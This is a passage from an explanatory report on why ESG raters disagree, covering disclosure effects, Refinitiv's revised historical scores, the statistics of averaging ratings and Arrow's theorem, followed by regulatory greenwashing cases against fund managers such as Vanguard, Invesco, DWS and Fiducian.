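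Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else might drive both disclosure and disagreement. Christensen and colleagues therefore used laws and stock exchange rules that made ESG disclosure compulsory in different countries in different years. They compared how disagreement changed for the affected companies and for companies elsewhere. Disagreement rose more where disclosure had become compulsory, and it had not been rising in the year before. The researchers advise caution because most of the affected companies come from a few countries and some mandates, such as Greece's, had little effect on what companies published. The 2022 published version reports the same main result.

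Christensen and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. One is that disclosure gives raters more measures to choose from. If a company publishes only its rate of injuries that led to lost working time, every rater will probably use it to judge workplace safety. If it also publishes deaths and lost workdays, raters can pick different figures. The other is that raters read the same figure differently, because nobody has settled what a good injury rate is. The researchers couldn't tell which matters more, since raters don't reveal all the metrics they use. Disclosure on environmental and social matters consistently raised disagreement, while disclosure on governance, where standards of good practice are older, mostly did not.

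Their measure of disagreement put the ratings on a common scale but did not equalise the spread of scores. Thomson Reuters' ratings had a standard deviation of 24.5 points, against 9.8 for Sustainalytics. Two raters can therefore give a company the same rank and still differ by many points because one spreads its scores more widely. This could explain some of the extra disagreement about companies that publish a lot.

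However, Christensen and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Kimbrough, Wang and Wei, who found that two raters disagreed less about companies that published a report under the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of reporting standards. This may mean that standardising disclosure reduces disagreement even though increasing its volume doesn't. In his 2025 summary, Berg calls standardising what companies disclose beneficial. Christensen and colleagues expect the link between more disclosure and more disagreement to weaken, and perhaps reverse, as analysts settle on common measures.

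### Filling in missing data

Raters can agree about a company that publishes nothing because they fill the gap in the same way. Analysts described two rules of thumb to Christensen and colleagues. If one company is silent on a subject that matters in its industry, they assume it performs badly. If nearly the whole industry is silent, they assume the subject is unimportant and give the company the industry average. Two raters who follow these rules will give similar scores without knowing anything about the company's conduct. Some of the agreement that is lost when a company discloses more therefore came from these shared rules.

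A change at Refinitiv shows how much scores can depend on a rater's rule for unreported data. Until April 2020, Refinitiv gave companies half the maximum score for an item they did not report, and afterwards it gave them zero. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) compared scores downloaded in February and September 2020 for the same companies and years. In the sample, 86% of companies lost points. The average fall was 7.8 points out of 100, and some scores moved by as much as 25. Refinitiv also adjusted its industry weights and its treatment of company size, but Kiesel and Schnitzler say that these adjustments don't explain why most companies' scores fell.

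A change meant to encourage openness raised the ratings of companies with thorough reports. These companies tended to have high carbon emissions, partly because heavy emitters have been under pressure to report for longer. As a result, many heavy polluters gained relative to companies that had simply published less.

### Policies and results

Raters can also have plenty of data and still learn little about conduct if most of the data describe policies. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* (Bijelic, Michel and Mann, 2025) sorted over 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products by topic and type. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Behind ESG ratings*, 68% of the metrics record companies' self-reported policies and activities, and 30% record outputs such as emissions, accidents or pay gaps. Only 17% of the metrics are outputs expressed as a quantity.

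The share is even higher for labour and human rights. According to Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025), more than 80% of the metrics in this area are companies' own reports of what they do, with no input from workers in the supply chain.

The 68% is a share of metrics, although Sustainable Investor's *ESG Metrics Not Sufficient* (2025) mistakenly gives it as a share of rating products. It also doesn't mean that policies determine 68% of a rating, because the OECD study did not examine weights and a rater could give its few output metrics most of the weight. An earlier OECD report suggests that environmental ratings don't work this way. According to Jessop (2021), it found that raters appeared to put less weight on negative environmental impacts than on disclosed policies and targets.

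Raters have practical reasons to score policies rather than results. Refinitiv, for example, asks whether a company has a water efficiency policy, which an analyst can answer from the annual report. But whether the company uses too much water depends on its products, its location and what other companies do. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*, a summary of the study by Christensen and colleagues, notes that outcomes leave more room for subjective interpretation than inputs such as policies. A rater who scored results instead of policies would learn more about conduct but might well agree less with other raters.

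About 15% of the metrics in the OECD study record controversies, such as scandals or lawsuits. These metrics cover actual events, but only those that somebody noticed. The OECD researchers warn that a company with few controversies may be well managed or may just get little public attention. A mine near a city with three newspapers would have more recorded controversies than a similar mine in a remote province.

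### Who pays the rater

Borrowers pay for most credit ratings, while investors have paid for most ESG ratings. A borrower who pays for a rating wants a high grade and can take its business to a more generous agency, a practice economists call ratings shopping. Berg and colleagues argue that ESG raters don't have this problem because the companies they rate aren't their customers. Their argument does not hold where companies pay for their own ESG ratings.

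Having borrowers pay for credit ratings has advantages too. The borrower's fee lets the agency publish the grade for everyone. The agency's analysts also deal directly with the borrower, whereas ESG raters rely mostly on public information, with exceptions such as S&P Global's questionnaire. An ESG rater paid by the companies it rates would be as tempted as a credit agency to rate its customers too highly, but there would be no record of defaults to reveal the inflated ratings.

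Investors don't always want a strict rater either. A fund manager whose clients' mandate rules out low-rated shares has more companies to choose from if the ratings are generous. Raters may also have ties other than fees to the companies they rate. Tang and colleagues found in 2020 that MSCI gave higher ESG scores to companies connected to it through institutional ownership (shareholdings by large investors such as fund managers). This could be favouritism, but these companies may also differ in size or in how much they report, and a higher score alone doesn't show that anyone at MSCI intended to help.

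Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) cite this finding in *Is History Repeating Itself?* as one reason to question the reliability of ratings. They focus on a different incentive. Investors choose between raters partly by how well the scores predict share returns, so a rater can sell its scores more easily if it can show that its highly rated companies beat the market.

### Refinitiv's rewritten scores

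When Refinitiv changed its method in April 2020, it applied the new method to past years as well. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared the scores for 2011 to 2017 in a September 2018 copy of its data with those in a September 2020 copy. The median overall score was 18% lower in the later copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the company-years in the top tenth of one copy were also in the top tenth of the other.

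They then tested whether companies with high scores later earned higher share returns. In the original data, the combined environmental and social score had practically no relation to returns (a t-statistic of 0.06, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance). In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher came with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year (a t-statistic of 2.43). An investor testing the new data would conclude that buying high-scoring companies had worked, but nobody could have followed that strategy at the time because those scores did not yet exist.

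The changes continued after the new method was in place. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, and Refinitiv did not announce the changes. Only 6% of companies had changes in their underlying data, so most of the score changes came from how Refinitiv combined the data. In March 2020, Refinitiv had told customers that it would not change scores more than three years old.

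Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suggest that Refinitiv plausibly rewrote the scores because it had an interest in a stronger link between scores and returns. Part of their evidence is that companies whose shares did well in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year in the new data. Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reported that a Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the study's claims.

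There are also innocent explanations for much of the rewriting. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, so correcting one company's data can move its competitors' scores, and a few corrections could change many scores slightly. Scoring missing data as zero could by itself have produced the link with returns if successful companies also reported more. Liang (2021), responding to an earlier draft in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*, points out that the rewriting was related to company characteristics in different directions for different subscores, which a single motive would not obviously produce. There is strong evidence that the past scores changed, but only circumstantial evidence about why.

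Anyone who wants to test a rating needs the scores as they stood at the time. Refinitiv began selling such a record as an additional subscription in January 2021, possibly in response to the study.

### Raising the score without improving conduct

Companies also have an incentive to raise their scores, especially when a chief executive's bonus depends on a rating. Suppose the electronics company in MSCI's made-up privacy example pays its chief executive for a higher score. Raising its two weak indicators from 5 to 10 would add almost a full point, offsetting about three-quarters of the deduction for controversies. If those indicators record staff training and audits, the company can do this in a year without preventing any data breaches.

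Several studies reviewed by Kiesel and Schnitzler offer some evidence that companies respond to ESG ratings with superficial changes. Clementino and Perkins interviewed 18 Italian companies and concluded that the companies mainly improved their disclosure rather than their performance. Slager and Gond studied 60 companies in several countries and found that many took symbolic steps to improve their ratings. Cornaggia and Cornaggia tracked monthly changes in Sustainalytics' criteria from 2011 to 2019 and found that companies responded with small efforts that did not change their operations.

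Chatterji and Toffel found in 2010 that companies with poor first ratings went on to improve their performance more than companies with good ones. Some of the difference may be because very poor performers have more room to improve, but the finding is evidence about performance, not only paperwork. Serafeim and Yoon found that the average of several raters' scores predicts future ESG news about a company, which would be surprising if ratings reflected only presentation.

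Kiesel and Schnitzler's results are mixed. Among companies that lost more than 10 points in Refinitiv's 2020 scoring change, 40% had published a sustainability report before the change, and over 80% had two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. These increases began before the change, so Kiesel and Schnitzler don't claim it caused them. The companies that gained points, many of them heavy emitters, later reduced their emissions relative to their size, but the results for total emissions were not statistically significant.

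Disagreement among raters weakens a company's incentive to make expensive improvements. Suppose a safer factory costs a company $1 million, and a better rating from either of two raters would be worth $600,000 through cheaper loans and new investors. If both raters notice the improvement, the company gains $200,000. If only one does, it loses $400,000, and a company that can't tell in advance which will happen may leave the factory as it is. Berg and colleagues predict this kind of underinvestment in general terms, but they did not measure how much improvement companies forgo.

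Raters seem to send less mixed signals about reporting. The companies that lost most from Refinitiv's change also later improved their S&P Global scores and became more likely to answer S&P Global's questionnaire. A company can expect credit from more than one rater for publishing a report or filling in a form, which costs far less than rebuilding a factory.

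## Whether disagreement is error or a difference of values

When two raters score the same company differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may be measuring different things. The average correlation of 0.54 fits either explanation. An investor who thinks the raters make mistakes should buy several ratings and average them. But if one rater scores the risk to the company and another scores the harm the company does, their average measures neither.

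Engert (2023), in *ESG Ratings—Guiding a Movement in Search for Itself*, compares raters who disagree on purpose to political parties that offer investors different programmes. He contrasts them with raters who all aim at one target and often miss it. He thinks both descriptions are partly true, but that much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of measuring, since measurement divergence is the largest of its three sources.

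### What averaging can do

Psychologists met the same problem with mental tests, and in 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for it. It gives the reliability of an average, meaning the share of its variation that comes from real differences between companies rather than from error. For k raters whose scores have an average correlation of r:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

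With six raters and a correlation of 0.54, this is 3.24 / 3.70, or about 0.88. The formula splits each standardised score into a part that all raters share, with a variance of 0.54, and an independent error, with a variance of 0.46. Averaging six ratings cuts the error variance to a sixth, about 0.08, and leaves the shared part unchanged. The average would then be a rather good measure, with a correlation of about 0.94 with the true quantity, compared with 0.73 for a single rating.

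That holds only if the raters are trying to measure the same quantity. Suppose three of them measure risk to the company perfectly, the other three measure its impact on other people perfectly, and risk and impact have a correlation of 0.23. Six of the fifteen pairs of raters agree exactly and nine have a correlation of 0.23, so the average is again 0.54 and the formula again gives 0.88, even though no rater has made an error. For an investor who cares about impact, the six-rater average would have a correlation of just under 0.8 with it, whereas a single rating from one of the three companies that measure impact would be a perfect measure.

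Real raters don't divide so neatly, and no pair in the 2014 data agrees perfectly. But the two lowest correlations both involve MSCI, which claims to measure only risk to the company. Engert argues that no single rating can measure both that risk and the company's effect on the world. A firm with a famous consumer brand runs a bigger financial risk by ignoring a social problem than an obscure firm does, even if both do the same harm. A firm that sells a factory before rising seas flood it protects its shareholders but does nothing for the climate.

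The formula also can't detect a less extreme case, in which raters share a common core but each adds its own emphasis, perhaps because its customers care a lot about product safety. The calculation counts whatever the raters don't share as error, so the average removes each rater's emphasis along with its mistakes, which is a loss for customers who chose a rater for that emphasis.

Shared mistakes cause the opposite problem, because they look like agreement. If a tenth of the variation in every rater's scores came from the same faulty estimates of missing data, the correlation between raters could still be 0.54, but the reliability of the six-rater average would be 0.71, rather than 0.88 without the shared error. Adding more such raters would never raise it above 0.81.

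### The signal in noisy ratings

Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) tried to separate signal from noise in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, a study by Berg, Kölbel, Pavlova and Rigobon. They assume that each rater's score equals the company's true ESG performance plus a random error. Errors of this kind hide relationships. If good performers really do earn higher share returns, a rater who mistakes some poor performers for good ones will find a smaller difference in returns than actually exists:

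measured effect = true effect × Var(performance) / (Var(performance) + Var(error))

The researchers predicted each rater's score from the other raters' scores, then related returns to the prediction instead of the score. If the raters' errors are independent, the prediction keeps what the scores have in common and drops the first rater's error. The data covered seven raters and 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020, and the average correlation between raters was only 0.36. With the predicted scores, the estimated effect of ESG performance on returns rose by a median factor of 2.1.

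The size of the increase also indicates how noisy each rater is, with noise estimated at between 23.7% and 98.5% of the variation in a rater's scores. Truvalue Labs, whose software compiles scores from online information and updates them daily, was the noisiest, but its scores still helped to predict the others'. After the correction, only about 46% of the companies in MSCI's top and bottom fifths stayed there.

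In simulations, the method did better than a simple average, which gives a very noisy rater as much weight as a precise one. The true effect was 0.5, and one of the four raters was three times as noisy as the others. The noisy rating alone gave an estimate of 0.06, the average of all four gave 0.31, and the method gave 0.53.

Independence of errors is a strong assumption. The researchers tested it by checking whether different sets of raters led to the same estimate. Moody's scores failed this test in nearly every regression on share returns, and the researchers suspect that Moody's errors resemble those of other raters. The test can miss an error that all the raters share in the same form.

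The model also assumes one true performance, which the researchers define as error-free indicators combined with the weights that a "representative ESG investor" would choose. A rater who measures child labour accurately but gives it more weight than that investor does counts as noisy. Because both kinds of disagreement count as noise, the study can't show whether raters disagree over facts or values. The correction did raise most estimates for environmental and governance scores taken separately, which suggests that the noise doesn't come only from different weights for E, S and G. For social scores, it raised only two of four estimates.

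Other research finds that pooled ratings contain useful information for investors. Berg, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Returns of ESG Investing*, combined six raters' scores using averages, other statistical methods and voting rules. They measured the returns, beyond what standard risk factors explain, from buying the highest-scoring shares and selling the lowest-scoring ones short. With MSCI's ratings alone, the American portfolio of top and bottom quarters earned an extra 3.8% a year, and most of the other raters' portfolios earned little or nothing extra. The best combined scores earned an extra return of over 6% in the United States and Europe and over 9% in Japan. However, the best method was a statistical distance measure in the United States and a voting rule elsewhere, and an investor in 2014 would not have known which to pick.

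These returns are weak evidence about how companies behave. Investors put a lot of money into ESG funds during those years, and the funds bought highly rated shares, which raises their price whether or not the companies deserve it. Berg, Kölbel and colleagues accept this explanation and expect the link with returns to turn negative over a longer period. *The Cost of ESG Investing* (2022) reports that pooling several scores can be profitable but attributes the profits to mispriced shares. It finds no sign that the scores contain new information about systematic risk, the kind investors can't diversify away. A score that recorded only which companies ESG funds favored might have passed the same tests. Serafeim and Yoon's finding that average ratings predict later ESG news is better evidence about conduct.

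### Whether raters should use one standard

If disagreement is mostly error, common definitions and indicators look like the obvious remedy. Engert cites a 2021 report in which Eurosif, a European association for sustainable investment, criticized raters' varied methods and "divergent evaluations" and called for clearer signals to the market.

He also gives a reason to want a common standard even if raters never made mistakes. Investors who want to change companies' behaviour have to move share prices, which they can do only in large numbers. If half of them reward lower emissions and the other half reward paying more tax, neither group may have much effect. Companies also need to expect the reward to last before they spend money to earn it. A common standard would let these investors act together, though each would have to give up some of their own priorities.

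Engert doubts that investors and raters will agree on a common method. Each investor thinks about his own goals and not about how his choice of rating weakens everyone else's, and raters earn better fees if their products differ. Merging the raters would create a private company with something like a regulator's power, and he thinks it would need formal procedures and public accountability. Regulators have so far not prescribed a method.

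In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings. They argue that a standard would make an imperfect measure permanent, give companies a fixed formula to manipulate, and remove the incentive to develop better measures. For example, if regulators judged discrimination by the share of managers from disadvantaged groups, a company could promote the right number of people and go on mistreating them. Berg's 2025 summary repeats the concern that regulating how raters interpret ESG may hinder innovation.

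They do want other standards, under which companies would report the same facts in the same way, raters would publish their methods, and all raters would sort their scores into the same categories. They compare the present situation to phones that each need a different charger. With shared categories, an investor could replace one rater's water score with another's and keep the rest. Raters would still disagree, but they say this would be "divergence in opinion, not disagreement about facts".

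Separating facts from opinions is sensible, though harder than this division implies. Christensen and colleagues found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Companies can also study each rater's published criteria, so the risk of manipulation already exists. A single standard would mainly make manipulation more consequential, and would leave no second rater with different blind spots.

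Some rating providers defend the variety itself. Cindrak (2026), in *Regulating the Raters*, presents the response of the British ESG research firm Minerva to proposed UK rules on ratings. She calls methodological diversity "a feature of the market, not a deficiency", because ratings of financial risk and ratings that include impact measure different things. She also wants each provider to explain in plain language what its rating treats as material (important enough to count). Providers benefit commercially from being hard to compare, so their praise of diversity deserves some skepticism. But she is right that these ratings measure different things, and the variety is useful to buyers only if they also get the explanation.

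Critics at the other end consider the ratings too unreliable to use. *The Economist* made this case in July 2022. Berg, Jay and colleagues say it advised investors to focus on the environment or on carbon emissions alone, and they reply that emissions are not as well measured as people think. About 80% of the data provider Trucost's figures for companies' own emissions and purchased energy are estimates, as are about 95% of its figures for emissions elsewhere in their supply chains.

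Some disagreements about emissions are over who should answer for them, which better measurement can't settle. Berg, Jay and colleagues imagine a small town in Oregon that gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant running at full capacity. Amazon builds a data centre nearby and pays extra for the plant's entire output, so the town has to buy electricity from a coal plant. Under current practice, Amazon would report no emissions for the data centre and the town would be counted as using dirty power, although the coal is burning because of Amazon.

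### Values without a common unit

Even with perfect data on every category and full agreement on who was responsible for what, a rater would still have to decide how much a cleaner river counts relative to a safer factory. Value pluralists hold that some of the things we care about, such as honesty, health and fair pay, are separate goods with no common unit, so they can't be added up the way sums of money can.

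The garden furniture maker might choose between two purchasing agents. One never lies to a sawmill but buys fittings from a factory that pollutes a river. The other bluffs in negotiations but avoids polluters. Someone may find that neither is better overall. If the two were exactly equal, a tiny improvement in one, such as one fewer bluff in a thousand negotiations, should make it the better choice, yet many people would still hesitate. Some philosophers conclude that there is no exact exchange rate between honesty and avoiding pollution, while others think there is one and we are bad at finding it. Either way, a rater who scores one agent 72 and the other 70 has assumed a rate.

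People also disagree about the rates. Berg, Jay and colleagues say there is "no chance" of settling on one way to combine the categories, because some investors care most about climate change and others about discrimination or poverty. This is in tension with the assumption of a representative investor in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, three of whose four researchers also worked on the 2023 article. The assumption is defensible for predicting share prices, since a market combines investors' tastes in proportion to their money. It is much harder to defend as an account of the public good, since most people affected by a company own none of its shares.

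Adding up category scores also allows trades that few people would approve of. In an example from the same 2023 article, a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, an average of 40. If it treated women worse and LGBTQ+ people better, with scores of 50 and 30, its average would still be 40. Berg, Jay and colleagues suggest a non-linear rule instead. That would change how much a gain in one category offsets a loss in another, but any single score that moves smoothly with every category still lets a gain in one make up for some loss in another. A rater can prevent this by setting minimum scores or reporting the categories separately.

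### What Arrow's theorem proves

Combining everyone's rankings with a neutral procedure may not avoid the problem, because the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof in 1951 that limits what such procedures can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces the proof with a voting puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. The puzzle applies equally well to rankings of companies.

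Suppose three investors rank companies A, B and C. The one who cares most about climate ranks them A, B, C. The one who cares most about labour ranks them B, C, A, and the one who cares most about taxes ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a circle with no best company.

Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He required five things of it:

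- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle (social ordering).
- If everyone prefers A to B, it puts A above B (weak Pareto).
- Its order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).

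With at least two people and at least three alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. A rater therefore can't justify its list of companies by claiming to have derived it from the public's rankings with a rule that is fair in all these ways.

The theorem does not prove that composite scores are impossible or meaningless. Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs, because he saw no sense in comparing the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Amartya Sen later studied what is possible when the inputs are comparable measurements, and the Encyclopedia also describes a way to avoid Arrow's result by using grades. A weighted sum of category scores takes numbers as inputs. If we treat the categories as Arrow's voters, it always gives a ranking, respects unanimity, compares any two options without regard to a third, and lets no single category always decide the ranking. It can do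 this because its weights set an exchange rate between categories, and people with different values dispute that rate.

Some raters, such as Refinitiv, lose part of this advantage by turning data into ranks. For example, three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, might get 2, 1 or 0 points for their rank in each of two categories. Ash ranks first on emissions, followed by Birch and then Cedar. Birch ranks first on safety, followed by Cedar and then Ash, so Birch wins with 3 points to Ash's 2. If Cedar then overtakes Birch on emissions and drops behind Ash on safety, Ash wins with 3 points to Birch's 2, although only Cedar's performance has changed. This breaks Arrow's independence condition. Arrow called his conditions value judgements, and a rater could reject this one, but it should then warn customers that a company's place can depend on how its competitors perform.

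The theorem also does not stop an investor who knows her own priorities from setting her own weights and getting a consistent ranking. Some comparisons come out the same under any weights. Any weighted average of the six raters' 2014 ratings would put Heineken ahead of Intuitive Surgical, for example, but the order of the many companies in between changes with the weights.

### How much better data could settle

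Better data would reduce disagreement most on recorded facts. Raters differ even on whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board, which a difference in values can't explain. Raters could also replace many of their estimates with real figures if companies had to measure emissions and injuries in the same way.

Where several good measures exist, as for workplace safety, data alone won't make raters agree. They would need to choose the same measure, which might be fairly easy for injuries and very hard for the treatment of indigenous peoples. The Oregon electricity case also requires a convention about responsibility rather than more data.

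Raters with perfect information could still disagree about whether to include taxes, how much weight to give a spill, or whether to rate risk or harm. Governments have also struggled to settle such questions. Engert describes the European Union's official list of sustainable activities, which set off lawsuits and a political fight over whether nuclear power belongs on it. A planned counterpart for social goals was reportedly shelved in 2022. Even a complete list would define what counts as sustainable without ranking one good cause above another.

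The share of ESG rating divergence that comes from measurement includes mistakes, estimates for missing data and differences of judgement, and nobody has measured how large each part is. To separate them, someone would have to give several raters the same verified file on each company, ask them to score the same categories, and see how much disagreement remained.

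## Funds penalised for misleading ESG claims

Raters disagree so much that ESG ratings can rarely prove whether a fund's holdings are socially responsible. It is easier to prove that a fund manager did not do what it told investors it would. Since 2022, authorities in the United States, Australia, Luxembourg and Germany have penalised fund managers for greenwashing, which means making sustainability claims that mislead because practice does not match them.

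Most of the claims in these cases were process claims, meaning claims that someone followed a stated procedure. For example, managers said that their analysts considered ESG information, or that a screen kept certain companies out of a fund. A claim that a good result followed, such as lower emissions, is an outcome claim. Regulators can often check a process claim against the firm's own records.

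### Vanguard's unscreened bonds

In August 2018 Vanguard Investments Australia launched the Vanguard Ethically Conscious Global Aggregate Bond Index Fund. The fund followed an index that Bloomberg designed at Vanguard's request, and MSCI did the ESG research for the index. Vanguard told investors that this research was used to screen the bonds against ESG criteria and exclude those that broke them. It made the claim in a media release, a video interview, a presentation, its website and twelve product disclosure statements, which describe a fund to Australian investors.

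In February 2021, about 74% of the fund's securities by market value had gone through no ESG research or screening, according to the Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024). Most of these were bonds from governments and related bodies, or securitised bonds, which are backed by pools of loans.

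The screen for company bonds had smaller gaps, but 6.4% of these bonds by value were not screened. MSCI generally researched only listed companies. If several companies shared a stock exchange ticker, it researched the one with the most debt and applied the result to the others. From July 2020, the fossil fuel screen also did not cover companies that earned money from transporting thermal coal or exploring for it. At least twelve issuers in the fund broke the criteria.

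Vanguard knew of the main gap before the launch. On 31 July 2018 MSCI told a senior manager at Vanguard that the screen did not apply to treasury, sovereign or securitised bonds. On 21 August the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, an industry body that Vanguard had asked to certify the fund, sent Vanguard an assessment that put the screened share of the fund at 15–16%. A Vanguard analyst replied that the share was 48%. On 30 August Vanguard issued the media release, which implied that all the securities were screened. In October the senior manager who had heard from MSCI in July asked Bloomberg to correct a fact sheet that wrongly listed treasury bonds as screened. In December the same manager gave the video interview and the presentation.

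Justice O'Bryan found that Vanguard had made the statements in the release, the interview and the presentation with reckless disregard for their accuracy, although both sides agreed that it had not meant to break the law. A Vanguard director traced the problem partly to the company's structure. One team understood the index and another maintained the disclosure documents, but Vanguard had no formal process for passing on what the first team knew.

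The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the country's financial markets, asked for a penalty of A$21.6 million. Vanguard suggested between A$9 million and A$11.25 million, and the court ordered A$12.9 million. Vanguard also had to display a "Notification of Misconduct" on its web pages for a year.

ASIC alleged that investors had lost the chance to invest according to their values, but did not claim that any had lost money. Vanguard argued that the misstatements had not mattered much to investors, because withdrawals did not rise materially after it disclosed the problem in 2021. The judge was not persuaded, since tax and past returns affect decisions to sell differently from decisions to buy.

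ASIC lost on the one question of liability that Vanguard contested. Vanguard argued that its disclosure statements and website had promised screening only for company bonds, and the court agreed. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Largest greenwashing penalty so far of $12.9m imposed on Vanguard* notes that the penalty therefore relates to conduct that Vanguard had admitted. That precise wording took government bonds out of the case against those documents, which remained misleading only because of the much smaller gap in screening company bonds.

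### ESG integration at Invesco and DWS

Many managers advertise "ESG integration", which usually means considering ESG information alongside financial information when choosing investments. It does not commit them to avoiding any company, so nobody can tell from a list of holdings whether a manager has done it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged Invesco Advisers, an American fund manager, with making misleading statements by claiming that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG-integrated". According to the SEC's order, as quoted by NYU Law, Invesco made the claims to fund boards, to prospective clients and in marketing between about April 2020 and July 2022.

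The percentages included passive exchange-traded funds, which copy an index. A fund that copies a general share index buys whatever is in the index, without considering ESG information. Simpson Thacher's *Invesco Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025), a law firm's account, reports that Invesco did not assess its assets strategy by strategy, and that senior members of the group that ran these funds had warned that the classification was a problem. Invesco had announced that it would integrate ESG into 100% of its assets. JD Supra's *SEC Charges Invesco Advisers for Making Misleading ESG Claims* reports that some employees proposed limiting this goal to actively managed strategies or funds with an ESG purpose. Invesco did not make the change.

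Invesco also had no written policy defining ESG integration, so it had published a percentage without settling what counted towards it. It paid US$17.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

In 2023 the SEC issued an order, *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc*, against the American subsidiary of DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. According to the order, DWS published a policy on its American website that required analysts to include material ESG factors in their valuations and research reports. DWS also had a tool called the ESG Engine, which combined data from several outside vendors and graded thousands of issuers from A to F. In a magazine article that DWS paid for in 2019, an executive claimed that every investment team used the Engine to make decisions. DWS's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published article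 still said "every".

DWS had almost no way to tell whether its staff followed the policy. It had no formal process for checking whether they had consulted the Engine. Until September 2021, its research report template had no field for the ESG criteria an analyst had considered. In 2018 and 2019, the team responsible for integration was one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional checks. Some senior portfolio managers did not know the policy existed.

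In late 2020 the team checked a sample of that year's research notes. Only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. DWS left the policy on its website and did not correct its answers to prospective clients.

The SEC penalised DWS for presenting the policy as a working requirement when DWS lacked the controls to know whether that was true. It did not find that the analysts had ignored ESG matters in the other notes. An analyst might have considered a company's pollution record, decided that it didn't affect the bond, and written nothing, and without a record neither DWS nor anyone else could tell. The SEC did not have to show intent to deceive, because simple negligence is enough under the provisions it used.

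DWS paid US$19 million without admitting or denying the findings. Press reports often give US$25 million, but the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) shows that the other US$6 million was for failures in money-laundering controls. In a separate German case, the Frankfurt public prosecutor's office fined DWS €25 million in April 2025 for significantly overstating its green credentials, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

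According to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG*, DWS noted that the SEC's order alleged no material misstatements in the company's financial disclosures or its funds' prospectuses. The article compares the settlement with two earlier ones over ESG policies and procedures, in which BNY paid US$1.5 million and Goldman Sachs Asset Management paid US$4 million.

### Funds that broke their own exclusions

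A promise to exclude an industry is easier to check than a promise to consider ESG information, because an investigator can compare the fund's holdings with a definition of the industry.

The Australian pension provider Mercer stated that its "Sustainable Plus" options would not invest in companies involved in alcohol production, gambling, or the extraction or sale of carbon-intensive fuels. The options held investments in 49 such companies according to *And the record greenwashing penalty goes to…* (Aligiannis, 2026), and in 19 according to a later court summary. Mercer accepted that it had misled people, and the court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$11.3 million. Another pension fund, Active Super, claimed to have eliminated or restricted investments in gambling, coal mining, oil sands and Russian companies, but still held them. Its trustee had to pay A$10.5 million.

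In the United States, WisdomTree paid a US$4 million penalty in 2024. Its funds had broken their own criteria by investing in companies involved in fossil fuels and tobacco, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Invesco $17.5 Million for Misleading ESG Investing Claims*.

Luxembourg's financial regulator issued its first ESG-related fine over a fund run by the British insurer Aviva. According to Mondaq's briefing, the regulator found that the fund had not effectively applied its strategy of excluding certain assets and had not pursued the sustainable development goals named in its prospectus. The briefing does not give the amount of the fine.

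ESG ratings would not have helped in any of these cases. All six raters that Berg and colleagues compared gave Heineken good scores in 2014, but a fund that promises to hold no alcohol producers breaks that promise by owning Heineken shares, no matter how well the company treats its workers.

### Fiducian's vaguer promise

An Australian case involved a promise that was much harder to check. Fiducian Investment Management Services opened its Diversified Social Aspirations Fund in 2015, after its financial planners warned that they might lose clients who wanted an ethical option. Fiducian said in its disclosure statements that the fund's portfolios held companies "that aim to be positive for society and for the environment". It listed kinds of companies to avoid, such as those that pollute unnecessarily or exploit people through low wages, and said that it constantly monitored the managers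 it invested through.

Fiducian put the money into portfolios run by other managers, two at a time, and each portfolio had its own screen. One screen was a non-binding guideline to exclude companies that earned more than 10% of their revenue from thermal coal, gambling and several other activities. None of the screens excluded fossil fuels completely, and at various times the portfolios held shares in BHP, Woodside, Santos and Shell.

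According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *In the matter of Fiducian Investment Management Services Pty Ltd* (2026), Fiducian never formally compared the holdings with its own statements. Its investment committee monitored only financial performance, and Fiducian never obtained a complete list of the shares in one of the underlying funds.

Planners had complained repeatedly about the fund. One wrote in 2020 that it was potentially the least green product in the sustainable market, and another felt uncomfortable offering it to clients. In October 2021 a member of the investment team suggested excluding fossil fuels. The executive chair replied the next day that ESG was "still a fad" and that Fiducian should not spend much time on it. Fiducian made no substantive change before closing the fund in May 2024.

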